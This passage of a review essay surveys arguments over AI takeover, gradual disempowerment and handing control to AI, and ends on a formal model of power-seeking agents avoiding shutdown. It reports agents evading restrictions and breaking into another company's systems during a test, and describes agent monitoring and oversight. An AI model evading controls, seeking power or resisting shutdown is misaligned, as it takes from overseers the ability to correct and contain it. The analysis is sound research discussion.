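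They conclude that nobody could escape the politics of a bureaucracy by replacing it wholesale with AI. Government offices are frustrating partly because they must serve several goals, such as fairness, speed and local knowledge, that can't be measured on a single scale. A design that fixes one problem often worsens another, and a language model has no objective way to weigh the goals against each other. Officials might also learn to word their questions to get the answers they want from the model. In *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, published in Programmable Mutter, Farrell criticises accounts of advanced AI that treat bureaucracy as a chain of command in which lower ranks fail to carry out orders from the top. He thinks this picture helped inspire Elon Musk's cuts to the American civil service.

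This is a good argument that AI would govern imperfectly, but it doesn't show that people would remain in charge. Human officials have no objective way to weigh fairness against speed either, but they still decide, and others live with the result. An organisation of AI agents could do the same, with its own disputes and blind spots, and still be fast and cheap enough to displace the human one. Farrell and Shalizi need their further claim that models are not agents at all to rule this out.

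In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues compare large models to print, markets and libraries, which let people use what other people know. They argue that such technologies work only because individual people can act on a changing world, revise their beliefs about it and set new goals. The comparison works well for a chatbot that answers one question at a time, but much less well for an agent that works on a project for a day, tests its ideas and changes its plan when they fail. Autonomy weakens this argument more than most of the sceptics' other arguments, although an agent may do all of these things and still take its overall goal from a person.

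### Planning in an unpredictable world

Unpredictable events can ruin even a brilliant plan. In the November 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that extra intelligence helps less the further ahead a plan reaches, because chance events outweigh the planner's skill.

Suppose that small errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately would then extend a useful forecast by only about 20 days, because the error would grow back in about ten doublings. Measuring it a million times more accurately would extend the forecast by only about 40 days. If politics and business are similarly chaotic, a vastly superior mind might see only slightly further ahead than a good human strategist.

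Barak and Edelman also made the right comparison, between an AI with long-range plans of its own and people with AI tools for short, well-defined jobs such as writing a program or analysing data. The tools would let people share the gains in those jobs, where extra intelligence helps most. People would be at only a small disadvantage in strategy, where it helps least.

*AI Can't Beat Stupid*, a 2023 article in The New Atlantis by the social scientist Adam Elkus, describes another source of unpredictability, which the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz called friction. Information is wrong, equipment breaks, and other people don't do what the planner needs. Vladimir Putin planned the 2022 invasion of Ukraine in near isolation and relied on informants and officers who told him what he wanted to hear. An AI that depended on human accomplices would have the same trouble, because some of them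 would lie to it or cheat it. Uber and Lyft drivers have already colluded to raise fares by tricking the software that manages them. Elkus doesn't think this refutes the takeover scenarios, but he argues that friction in them hampers people and never machines.

Narayanan and Kapoor use this argument to predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They repeat the prediction in a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. The blogger Scott Alexander objected that evolution did not select people for forecasting accuracy, so there is no reason to think people are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability depends on tools and training as well as biology, and that better AI also raises human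 ability.

The argument's main weakness is that an agent can win a contest without seeing far ahead. A trader with a 51 per cent chance of winning each of 10,000 independent, even-money bets of one pound has about a 98 per cent chance of finishing with a profit. A fast agent could similarly make a short plan, watch what happened and plan again, gaining a little each time. Friction also hurts everyone, but a rival that recovers from it in minutes has an advantage over one that has to hold a meeting first. However, an AI attempting a takeover may get few tries, because people would respond to the first one they noticed. Uncertainty protects people better against a single elaborate plot than against a gradual build-up of money and influence.

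METR's finding that agents can complete much longer tasks weakens the argument somewhat, because it shows that agents can recover from many of their mistakes. But those tasks have checkable answers and no opponents, so they are a poor test of strategy. Barak has since joined OpenAI to work on alignment. In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025), he argued that the safety problem would not solve itself, and that humanity could survive a superintelligence with the wrong goals.

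### Owners and their tools

People already own software that is better than they are at arithmetic, chess and finding a route across a city, and it has made them more powerful. Grace argues that AI agents should be compared with people using the best AI tools of the day, because those tools keep raising what people can do. An AI agent that made pictures in late 2022 would have been far faster than an artist in 2015, but hardly faster than an artist using the image generators available in 2022.

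Agents do have some advantages over a person with a tool. They keep the final goal in view at every step, and they don't lose time passing work back and forth. Grace expects the second advantage to matter mostly for quick, minor tasks. Someone who is good at mental arithmetic may buy cheaper groceries, but for a large financial decision anybody can take the time to find a calculator. This argument is weaker for a cyberattack or a fast-moving market, where a large decision may also have to be quick.

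A person who does valuable work earns wages and can save them, invest them or use them to gain influence, but an AI system's earnings go to its owner. Unless it can divert money or covertly use its work to pursue its own aims, a very productive system may make its owner rich and gain nothing itself. Employers also have reason to prefer a slightly less able person to a system whose aims they can't verify.

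To test the takeover argument, Grace rewrites it with corporations in place of AI systems. Corporations have goals that differ from most people's, can do far more than any individual, and seek money and influence. They cause real harm, yet people mostly keep them under control. She mentions ways AI systems might differ from corporations, including that corporations consist of people, who can rein them in. An argument that AI is more dangerous should then depend on such a difference and not on superior ability alone.

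The comparison with firms becomes less reassuring as AI agents replace a firm's employees. Employees can refuse an order, talk to a journalist or resign, and a firm run by agents would lack those checks unless somebody built substitutes. The owner's claim to the profits also gives no control if the owner can't tell what the agents are doing or can't afford to stop them. So the argument is strong for tools, but for agents it depends on how well the owner can supervise them. Grace considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but doesn't see how anyone could conclude that it is overwhelmingly likely.

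### Intelligence without ambition

The computer scientist Yann LeCun and the psychologist Steven Pinker think people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human motives onto machines. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article in Scientific American, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people want to dominate one another because they evolved as social animals that competed for status. They added that intelligence alone does not produce that desire, and that AI systems have no such evolutionary history. In his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker argued that being clever is different from wanting something, so we cannot infer from a system's intelligence whether it wants to conquer anyone.

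Bostrom accepts LeCun and Pinker's premise, which is close to his own orthogonality thesis. His case for conflict rests on instrumental convergence, which does not require an AI to want domination for its own sake. Their point therefore answers people who imagine a jealous or vengeful machine, but not Bostrom's argument.

Grace has a stronger objection to the argument that AI systems would seek power because it is useful for most goals. She would like "some good romance", and taking over the universe would probably help, but it would take absurdly more effort and resources than the usual methods. The same is true of nearly every goal that people have. Takeover becomes attractive only if it takes the system very little effort and few resources, and nobody can establish that from the usefulness of power alone. Thorstad and other philosophers have also questioned whether it follows at all that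 a system would seek power because power is useful.

More autonomy does not by itself make a system want to dominate, so it does not undermine LeCun and Pinker's point. It could weaken Grace's objection, because an agent that already holds passwords, money and the authority to hire people needs to do less to gain further power. If the agent also has long-term goals, the attempt could become worth the effort.

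### Limits set at deployment

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, presents the most developed alternative to the takeover view. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while people and organisations stayed in control. They complain that talk of "superintelligence" blurs the distinction between capability and power (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

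Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new ability to its effects into stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own delays. AI can pass the bar exam, but as Narayanan observes in a set of slides, lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. American air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the harm from the delay is obvious.

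These delays give people many chances to decide what an AI system may do. Summaries of *AI as Normal Technology* list methods such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and "least privilege", the rule that a program gets only the access its task requires. For instance, an AI that books travel might have a card with a low limit and no access to the company's main account. Getting better at planning wouldn't raise that limit. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AI research by AI to produce a takeover, because many limits on a system's power lie outside it and it can't remove them by improving its own design. One objection is that a capable enough system might find a flaw in the payment software or persuade an employee to raise the limit, so outside limits must themselves withstand attack.

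Kapoor and Narayanan stress that their economic and safety arguments are separate, and the journalist Derek Thompson accepts only the economic one. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) agrees that AI has so far affected the job market about as slowly as they predicted. But he thinks its dangers are unlike those of earlier technologies because new abilities can surprise even the developers. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Safety then depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. The same must be true of an AI system that attacks on its own initiative.

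In 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that controlling AI without first aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". In 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got past restrictions on what they could do, and in one case hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they paid too little attention to risks that arise before a system reaches customers, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how fast AI would improve at cyberattacks. They now say that control is not a solved problem, and that it will keep up with more capable agents only if companies and governments invest enough in it.

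Autonomous agents have weakened the argument from slow adoption more than any other sceptical argument. During development, an agent does not need customers to trust it or organisations to change how they work, so the only limits are those that the developer has built and maintained. Kapoor and Narayanan still think their broader view has held up. They argue that known methods would have stopped the break-in, and that the agents revealed their bad behaviour while they were still far from able to cause serious harm and poor at hiding what they had done.

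## The case that people would give control away

Sceptics say that power rests on property, law and the cooperation of other people, but people can hand all of these over to AI systems. A third group of writers expects people to lose control without any AI system wanting power, deceiving anyone or breaking a rule. Some of these writers describe a slow process that nobody intends, and others describe a deliberate handover, which leading AI companies argued about in public in November 2026.

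### Why institutions serve people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set out to explain why economies and governments serve most people tolerably well. One reason is that people steer institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that institutions can't run without people, a dependence that is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. Firms need workers, and customers with wages to spend. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even a dictator needs police who turn up for work. In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent of national output for over a century.

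AI could remove the need for human workers. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved into jobs that machines couldn't do. AI may compete in nearly all mental work, including the jobs that displaced workers would otherwise move into. Competition would push institutions to replace people with AI. A firm that insists on human review of every decision is slower and more expensive than a rival that doesn't, so investors prefer the rival. Employers also have to pay social contributions and follow safety rules for human staff, but have few such obligations for AI. People also react before AI can do the work. A student who expects AI to do most accountancy in five years won't train as an accountant, so firms will have fewer accountants to hire even if the AI arrives late.

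People could give control away without any person or AI system behaving badly. A manager who replaces a department with a cheaper and better service is doing her job. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system do what its designers intended would not be enough to prevent this loss of control.

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to culture. Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them, and an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, recommend and even consume most of what circulates, that limit weakens. This is the most speculative part of the paper. Its main example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News coverage of Sydney became training data for later models, and some models from other companies took on the same persona after a few lines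 of prompting. The paper accepts that Sydney did little harm.

When people lose control in one area, they also find it harder to resist losing it in the others. A company that grows by replacing workers can spend its profits lobbying against limits and advertising to make the replacement seem normal. For decades, the tobacco industry lobbied governments and advertised to shape public attitudes. The people who might object to the replacement, meanwhile, have less money and get more of their news through AI.

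The paper describes two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have a shrinking share of influence over the economy and the state. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The warning that the process could end in human extinction depends on absolute disempowerment, which requires several more things to go wrong than relative disempowerment.

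### A state funded by taxes on AI firms

As an invented example, suppose a country produces 1,000 billion in some currency and taxes wages at 30 per cent and profits at 20 per cent. AI then triples output and halves total wages, and the rest goes to companies as profit.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Wages | 600 | 300 |
| Profits | 400 | 2,700 |
| Tax from wages | 180 | 90 |
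| Tax from profits | 80 | 540 |
| Total tax | 260 | 630 |
| Share of tax from wages | 69% | 14% |

At first, household incomes don't fall and hospitals can get more money. Workers take home 210 after tax instead of 420, but the government can make up the difference and still have 420 for everything else, up from 260.

But the government now has different reasons to act. Before the change, if neglected schools and clinics had halved what workers earned, the government would have lost 35 per cent of its revenue. Now it would lose 7 per cent. Companies earning a third of all profits could once have put 10 per cent of revenue at risk by threatening to leave, and could now put 29 per cent at risk. When a data centre and a town need the same electricity, the finance minister has a strong reason to favour the data centre. Households also get half their income from the government, so they depend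 on it far more than it depends on them.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on their citizens. Their governments can ignore most people as long as they pay for the loyalty of the army and the elite. The comparison shows a real danger, but not necessarily an unavoidable one, since Norway has earned a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, with institutions that it built before the oil came. This suggests that a country would do better to settle how it will share the proceeds of AI while its government still needs its workers.

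### Votes, property and loyal AI systems

Retired people are a good counterexample to the tax argument. They pay little tax on wages and can't go on strike, yet governments court them because they vote. If votes protect pensioners, they might protect everyone. One answer is that pensioners live among workers, soldiers and officials who would object if the state stopped supporting their parents, and a fully automated state would have few such people to fear. Kulveit and colleagues add that elections could continue but matter less. Politicians might ask AI systems what to propose, how to draft it and what the existing law means, until neither politicians nor voters could understand the resulting legislation. This explains how votes might stop protecting people who have lost their economic leverage. It is less convincing about the years before that, when people would still have both votes and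 economic leverage and could use them to write protections into law.

People would also keep their property. The profits in the table belong to human shareholders, who could live on them without working. Kulveit and colleagues agree that people might stay wealthy through shares or public payments, but reply that owners could still lose their influence if AI systems made most of the economic decisions and the owners couldn't understand them. Their point about control is fair, but they concede a lot about welfare. A more serious problem with relying on property is that it protects only those who have it, and only while a state enforces their claim.

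The most hopeful objection is that loyal AI systems could defend people's interests. Everyone might have an adviser better than today's best lawyers, which would warn them when a new law threatened their influence and help them organise against it. The paper answers that each system can do exactly what its user asks while institutions drift away from what people want. A loyal assistant would help a manager cut staff, and another would help each dismissed employee write a better job application, but nobody would have asked either to preserve workers' bargaining power. A large company could also afford many more assistants than its critics could.

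However, a capable and loyal adviser ought to be able to notice the drift, explain it and suggest a remedy. People would still have the familiar problem of getting everyone to act together, but they would have better tools than before. Kulveit and colleagues state that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. That was true in 2025, when the field was young, but it doesn't show that no plan could work.

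*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. That assumption could fail because progress in AI relies on chip factories, electricity grids, courts that enforce contracts and customers who can pay. If disempowerment damaged these, it might also slow the technology causing it. The assumption is more plausible for relative disempowerment, in which the economy thrives, than for absolute disempowerment.

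### When a few people control obedient systems

The hope for loyal AI leaves open whom the systems would be loyal to. Governments have always needed police and soldiers, and have had to avoid angering them or the families they come from. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, or stand aside while others overthrow the government. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance and autonomous weapons to weaken both restraints. They add that AI officials would appeal to rulers because, if the ruler can control them, such officials don't take bribes, build their own followings or object on grounds of conscience.

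A few people could use obedient AI systems to gain control over everyone else. The systems would do what their operators wanted and pass every test of obedience, so this would not be an AI takeover. Better methods of controlling AI would make it easier. Developers could train systems to refuse certain orders, such as an order to help a government cancel an election, but operators would then have less control over those systems. How much a system should be able to refuse depends on whether disobedient machines or powerful people are the greater danger, and people who work on AI safety disagree about that.

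### A task, a decision and the power to take it back

People use the word "handover" for several things. If a town council asks an AI system to rank its roads by condition, and then votes on which to repair, it has delegated a task. If it lets the system choose the roads and pay the builders, and looks at the results once a year, it has delegated a decision. It still has control, because it can overrule the system or go back to voting. But if, over the next ten years, the council dismisses its engineers, stops keeping its own records and signs contracts under which builders take instructions only from the system, it has given up the power to take the decision back, even if it still has the legal right to do so.

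The council could reach that point without voting to. Each saving would be sensible, and the loss might go unnoticed until a new council tried to change course. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has a similar fear for whole societies. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes his prediction that within five to twenty years people may no longer understand finance, politics or science. Governments would still exist, but nobody in them could judge whether the systems they relied on were working well.

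Gradual disempowerment can be described as a process in which competition pushes institutions from delegating tasks to delegating decisions, and the institutions then lose, through disuse, the ability to reverse those decisions. In a deliberate handover, people would knowingly give up that ability.

### The argument for handing over

Supporters of handing over control usually begin with everyday cases. Once driverless cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers, insisting on human drivers means more people die. *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others think that if AI systems became better than any person at curing diseases and preventing disasters, refusing to hand over control in those areas would be irrational or even unethical.

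In a recent essay quoted in *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander takes this reasoning much further. He writes that if people were satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned, he would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity" than have people direct it. If the AI really were wiser and kinder than its makers, their instructions could only make its choices worse.

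The step from cars to government is the weakest part of this argument. Almost everyone agrees on what good driving is, and anyone can count crashes. But people disagree about how a society should weigh freedom against safety, or the living against future generations, so no record of results could prove that a system was the best judge of those trade-offs. Alexander's version also requires people to establish that the system is aligned, and the possibility of a treacherous turn makes that very hard.

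Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer, objects to handing control to AI even if the AI is benevolent. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean if people no longer decided where their civilisation was heading, or when most of humanity would have agreed to this. An employee of a large AI company told her that permanent disempowerment under a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and that it was much better than everyone dying. Such a person supports handing over control only because he thinks people can't stop superintelligence, and he would presumably change his mind if he thought they could.

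Nobody has good figures on how common these opinions are. Williams (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that Teslo estimates 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover. This is one observer's estimate, and it doesn't separate people who want a handover from those who only expect one.

### The quarrel of November 2026

Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser, thinks expectation is the more important of the two. His essay *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), which OpenAI published on 18 November, is adapted from a lecture he gave at Harvard in October. The title is his name for a widespread belief in the AI industry that AI will surpass people and then take over more and more of the running of companies and governments. The Harvard Crimson quotes him as saying that people share this belief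 because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they agree that it is good (*OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026).

Ball rejects both the outcome and its inevitability. He points out that if believers in the consensus had heard today's AI systems described five or ten years ago, they would probably have predicted much higher unemployment than there is. This is evidence that AI displaces people more slowly than its capabilities suggest, but weaker evidence about where the process ends. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues use, wages rise during the early years of automation and collapse shortly before it is complete, so a healthy labour market in 2026 fits their view as well as Ball's. Ball admits that he could be wrong, and thinks that "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window" if autonomous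 AI companies begin to beat human competitors, as Patel expects.

On 25 November, a week after Ball's essay, Mills reported in Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. For Amodei's views, she relied on his public remarks. He had said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI, and had suggested in a 2024 essay that AI systems might one day distribute economic resources according to what they thought it made sense to reward in people. Mills also noted that Amodei had spoken of many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that the company trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

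Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. Castro reports that Amodei compared rule by AI to autocracy and said that faster or better decisions would not justify the loss of self-determination. He accused the report of confusing AI that governs society with AI that completes a task from beginning to end, such as designing a cancer drug. *阿莫迪否认主张把自由意志交给AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that he also wrote that some automation should slow down or stop, and that AI which develops its own successors needs limits. He added that people may want to keep doing some things themselves, even if AI does them better, so that they still understand and control what matters.

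Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times, in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026), noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. Connor Williams argues that Amodei's writing can still reasonably be read as supporting handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the denial consistent with every public statement of Amodei's that he knew of.

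Most of the quoted remarks are compatible with Amodei's denial. A hospital that lets an AI system make life-critical decisions has delegated only those decisions, and can take them back. The 2024 remark about distributing resources is harder to reconcile with the denial, because deciding what people deserve is a large part of governing, although Amodei presented it as one possibility among others. Neither his denial nor the unnamed sources can settle what Anthropic's employees believe.

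The companies also compete for customers, and a reputation for wanting machines to rule would lose them business. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, said that society should not accept one. Amodei answered that rivals were repeating slogans about human control while building products that automate just as much. He seems to be right about that, since all of these companies sell agents that take over increasingly long tasks. The executives' statements rule out very little unless the executives also say which decisions people will keep and how.

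### Whether critics have an alternative

In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks hardly anyone has said this. He agrees that handover is a bad plan, but argues that every alternative he has seen, except not building superintelligence, is either worse or so unstable that it would collapse. In his view, most AI companies know that handover is unpopular and undesirable, have no better idea, and hope that someone will think of one later, perhaps with the help of wiser AI.

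The most detailed alternative Mowshowitz discusses is a proposal by Boaz Barak of OpenAI that people stay in control by using AI to monitor AI. Aligned systems would have to stay more capable than misaligned ones, and use that lead to keep the misaligned ones from becoming capable enough to endanger the world. Mowshowitz calls Barak's post excellent of its type, but notes that the plan requires a cap on the speed of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman have since proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

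Mowshowitz also quotes an OpenAI employee, writing under the name roon, who says that handover is easy to oppose in principle, but that for decades the most successful organisations have been those that gave most of themselves to the machines. Kulveit and colleagues describe the same competitive pressure.

The lack of a good alternative doesn't make handing over control acceptable. If Mowshowitz is right, people must choose between building superintelligence and keeping control, and his argument is a reason not to build it. He would be wrong if people could reliably supervise systems far more capable than themselves, because they could then delegate a great deal and still take back what they had delegated.

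### Sparrow's kind master

According to Mills, Elon Musk predicts that people will become "like pet Labradors" to a superintelligence. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow considers what would be wrong with that if the superintelligence were a kind owner.

Sparrow draws on Philip Pettit's work in the republican tradition of political philosophy. Pettit argues that people are unfree whenever someone else has the power to interfere with their choices without having to take their interests into account, even if that person never uses it. On the usual view, they are unfree only if someone actually interferes. A slave with a gentle master may spend every day as he likes, but only with the master's permission, which the master could withdraw tomorrow. To be free, the slave needs something that would stop the master from interfering, such as a law that others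 would enforce.

A superintelligence that could override any human choice would stand in the same position to all of humanity. Successful alignment would change the system's goals without removing this power. People might live long, comfortable lives, but only at its discretion. Sparrow concludes that superintelligence would be a disaster even if the alignment problem were solved, and that we should reconsider doing AI research at all if it really might produce a superintelligence. He counts merely having such power over people as domination, while Bales requires the AI to exercise it.

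A supporter of handover could reply that developers might build the system so that it couldn't act against people's interests. Its goals would then restrain it as a constitution restrains a government. But a constitution works because courts, voters and officials can act against a government that breaks it. If nobody could act against the AI, people would have only its good character to rely on, and Sparrow argues that people with a good master still aren't free. The reply succeeds only if something outside the system can still restrain it, and in that case people haven't fully handed over control.

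Others may accept Sparrow's account and still think the benefits outweigh the loss of freedom. Someone with a fatal illness might rather be cured under a kind master than die free, and Teslo's acquaintance at the AI company made a similar comparison for the whole species. Sparrow's argument shows that such people would be giving up something important, for everyone else as well as themselves, though it doesn't show that they are mistaken about what they would prefer.

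His argument allows a great deal of delegation. A council that lets an AI choose which roads to repair remains in control as long as it can take back the power to choose.

### How much people have delegated so far

Some of the most specific figures concern the development of AI itself. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released on 17 September 2026, proposes that AI companies measure how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their agents, and how they allocate computing power. It also reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, compared with less than 1 per cent in February.

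The meaning of "led" comes from a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, which the journalist 吕 (2026) describes in *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*. The scale runs from AL0, for work without AI, to AL5, for fully autonomous work. At AL3, people and AI collaborate. The 26 per cent is work at AL4, where a person gives Claude a high-level goal, Claude does most of the work from start to finish, and people supervise and check it and make the final decision. For example, after a data system fails overnight, an engineer might give Claude the error report and tell it to fix the problem. Claude then finds the cause, writes and tests a repair, reruns the system and explains what it did. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

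Anthropic admits that the line between collaborating and leading is partly subjective, so the exact size of the jump is uncertain. Its figures for code show a similar trend. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. By September, Claude's share was above 90 per cent, according to The Straits Times. Outsiders can check only part of this. METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

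By this definition, Anthropic has delegated tasks and kept the final decisions, but it has also delegated much of the checking. 吕 reports that about 30,000 agents were working in the company at any moment, and that they made over a billion decisions in August. Automated monitors check every action before it happens, and blocked about 0.002 per cent, or roughly 20,000. Other monitors flag about 100,000 conversations a week for a second look, and about 50 reach a human reviewer. Claude also reviews proposed changes to the company's code. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it, and a company in a race has an obvious reason to remove that bottleneck.

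People still decide what to work on. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. It measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

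Claude's judgement about what to do next is improving too. Anthropic asked models to suggest a better next step at 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session had ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 51 per cent for the best model in November 2025. Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, so this doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than they do. According to 吕, deciding what to do is still the weakest part of automated research at OpenAI, and people often have to step in on tasks longer than four hours.

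None of these percentages measures how hard it would be to take the work back. Kulveit and colleagues suggest closer measures, such as the share of major company decisions made mostly by AI systems and the amount of money those systems spend without supervision. For now there are only anecdotes. One Anthropic employee said they hadn't written any code themselves for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

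## Do capable agents seek power whatever their goals?

The risk of delegating so much work to AI systems depends partly on whether they would let people take it back. According to the informal argument from instrumental convergence, a very capable system would not, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power. Since 2019, computer scientists and philosophers have tried to prove some version of this claim. They have had some success for agents with randomly chosen goals in simple settings, but they disagree about how far those results apply to systems that developers have trained.

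### Wanting power and wanting all of it

Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence moves from the usefulness of certain things to the prediction that many agents would pursue them. Thorstad separates these two claims and adds a stronger one, which the takeover argument needs:

- **Goal realisation:** power would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals.
- **Goal pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
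- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue so much power that their success would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow gives a similar example in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire might help him get what he wants, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth, and he might fail anyway.

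An agent that does pursue power may want only a little. Most people work for a salary, few steal, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people would not enjoy ruling it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to states, which seek power but don't destroy all their competitors, perhaps because they care at least a little about the welfare of people in other countries.

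One reply is that the drawbacks of taking power would be so small for a superintelligence that it would take it anyway. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the drawbacks are small is already assuming something about the agent's desires. He is right about scruples, since no amount of skill makes robbery less objectionable to someone who hates robbing people. He is less convincing about the time required and the risk of failure, which shrink as ability grows and matter to any agent that cares about getting results.

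### A mathematical definition of power

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known attempt at a proof. It uses a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of an agent making a series of decisions. The model has a set of states, such as all the possible screens in Pac-Man. In each state the agent chooses an action, which leads to another state, sometimes with an element of chance. The next state depends only on the present state and the action, not on how the agent got there.

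Each state has a number called its reward, and the reward function, which lists these numbers, represents the agent's goal. A discount rate between 0 and 1, written γ, sets how much the agent values future rewards. If γ is 0.5, a reward one step away counts half as much as the same reward now, and one two steps away counts a quarter as much. If γ is close to 1, rewards in the distant future count almost as much as rewards now. A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does in every state, and an optimal policy yields the highest possible total discounted reward.

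Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power of a state, they consider many possible reward functions, work out the best an agent could do from that state under each, and take the average:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the highest discounted total reward that an agent starting in state s can collect, and R(s) is the reward for s itself. The formula subtracts R(s) because an agent has no control over where it already is. The fraction in front turns a total over all future steps into an average per step.

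Suppose a robot stands at a junction. If it goes left, it shuts down for good. If it goes right, it enters a corridor with three rooms, and it can stay forever in whichever room it chooses. Shutdown, the corridor and the three rooms each have a reward drawn independently at random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.

A robot that has shut down receives the same reward forever, and that reward averages 1/2. A robot in the corridor can choose the best of three rooms. The best of n such rewards averages n/(n + 1), so the best of three averages 3/4. The corridor therefore has a power of 3/4, compared with 1/2 for shutdown.

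The robot's choice also depends on how patient it is. If it barely discounts future reward, only the place where it ends up matters. There are four possible end states, each equally likely to be the best, and three of them lie beyond the corridor, so the robot goes right for 75 per cent of the possible reward functions. If 99 end states lay beyond the corridor instead of three, it would go right for 99 per cent of them.

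An impatient robot gives more weight to the corridor's reward. It compares the reward for shutdown with a mixture of the corridor's reward, weighted by 1 − γ, and the best room's reward, weighted by γ, and avoids shutdown if the mixture is larger. Since the shutdown reward is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the chance of this equals the mixture's average, (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4. When γ is 0, the chance is 50 per cent, so a robot that considers only the next step has no tendency to avoid shutdown. The chance rises to 62.5 per cent when γ is 0.5 and nearly 75 per cent when γ is 0.99.

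### Rearranging the rewards

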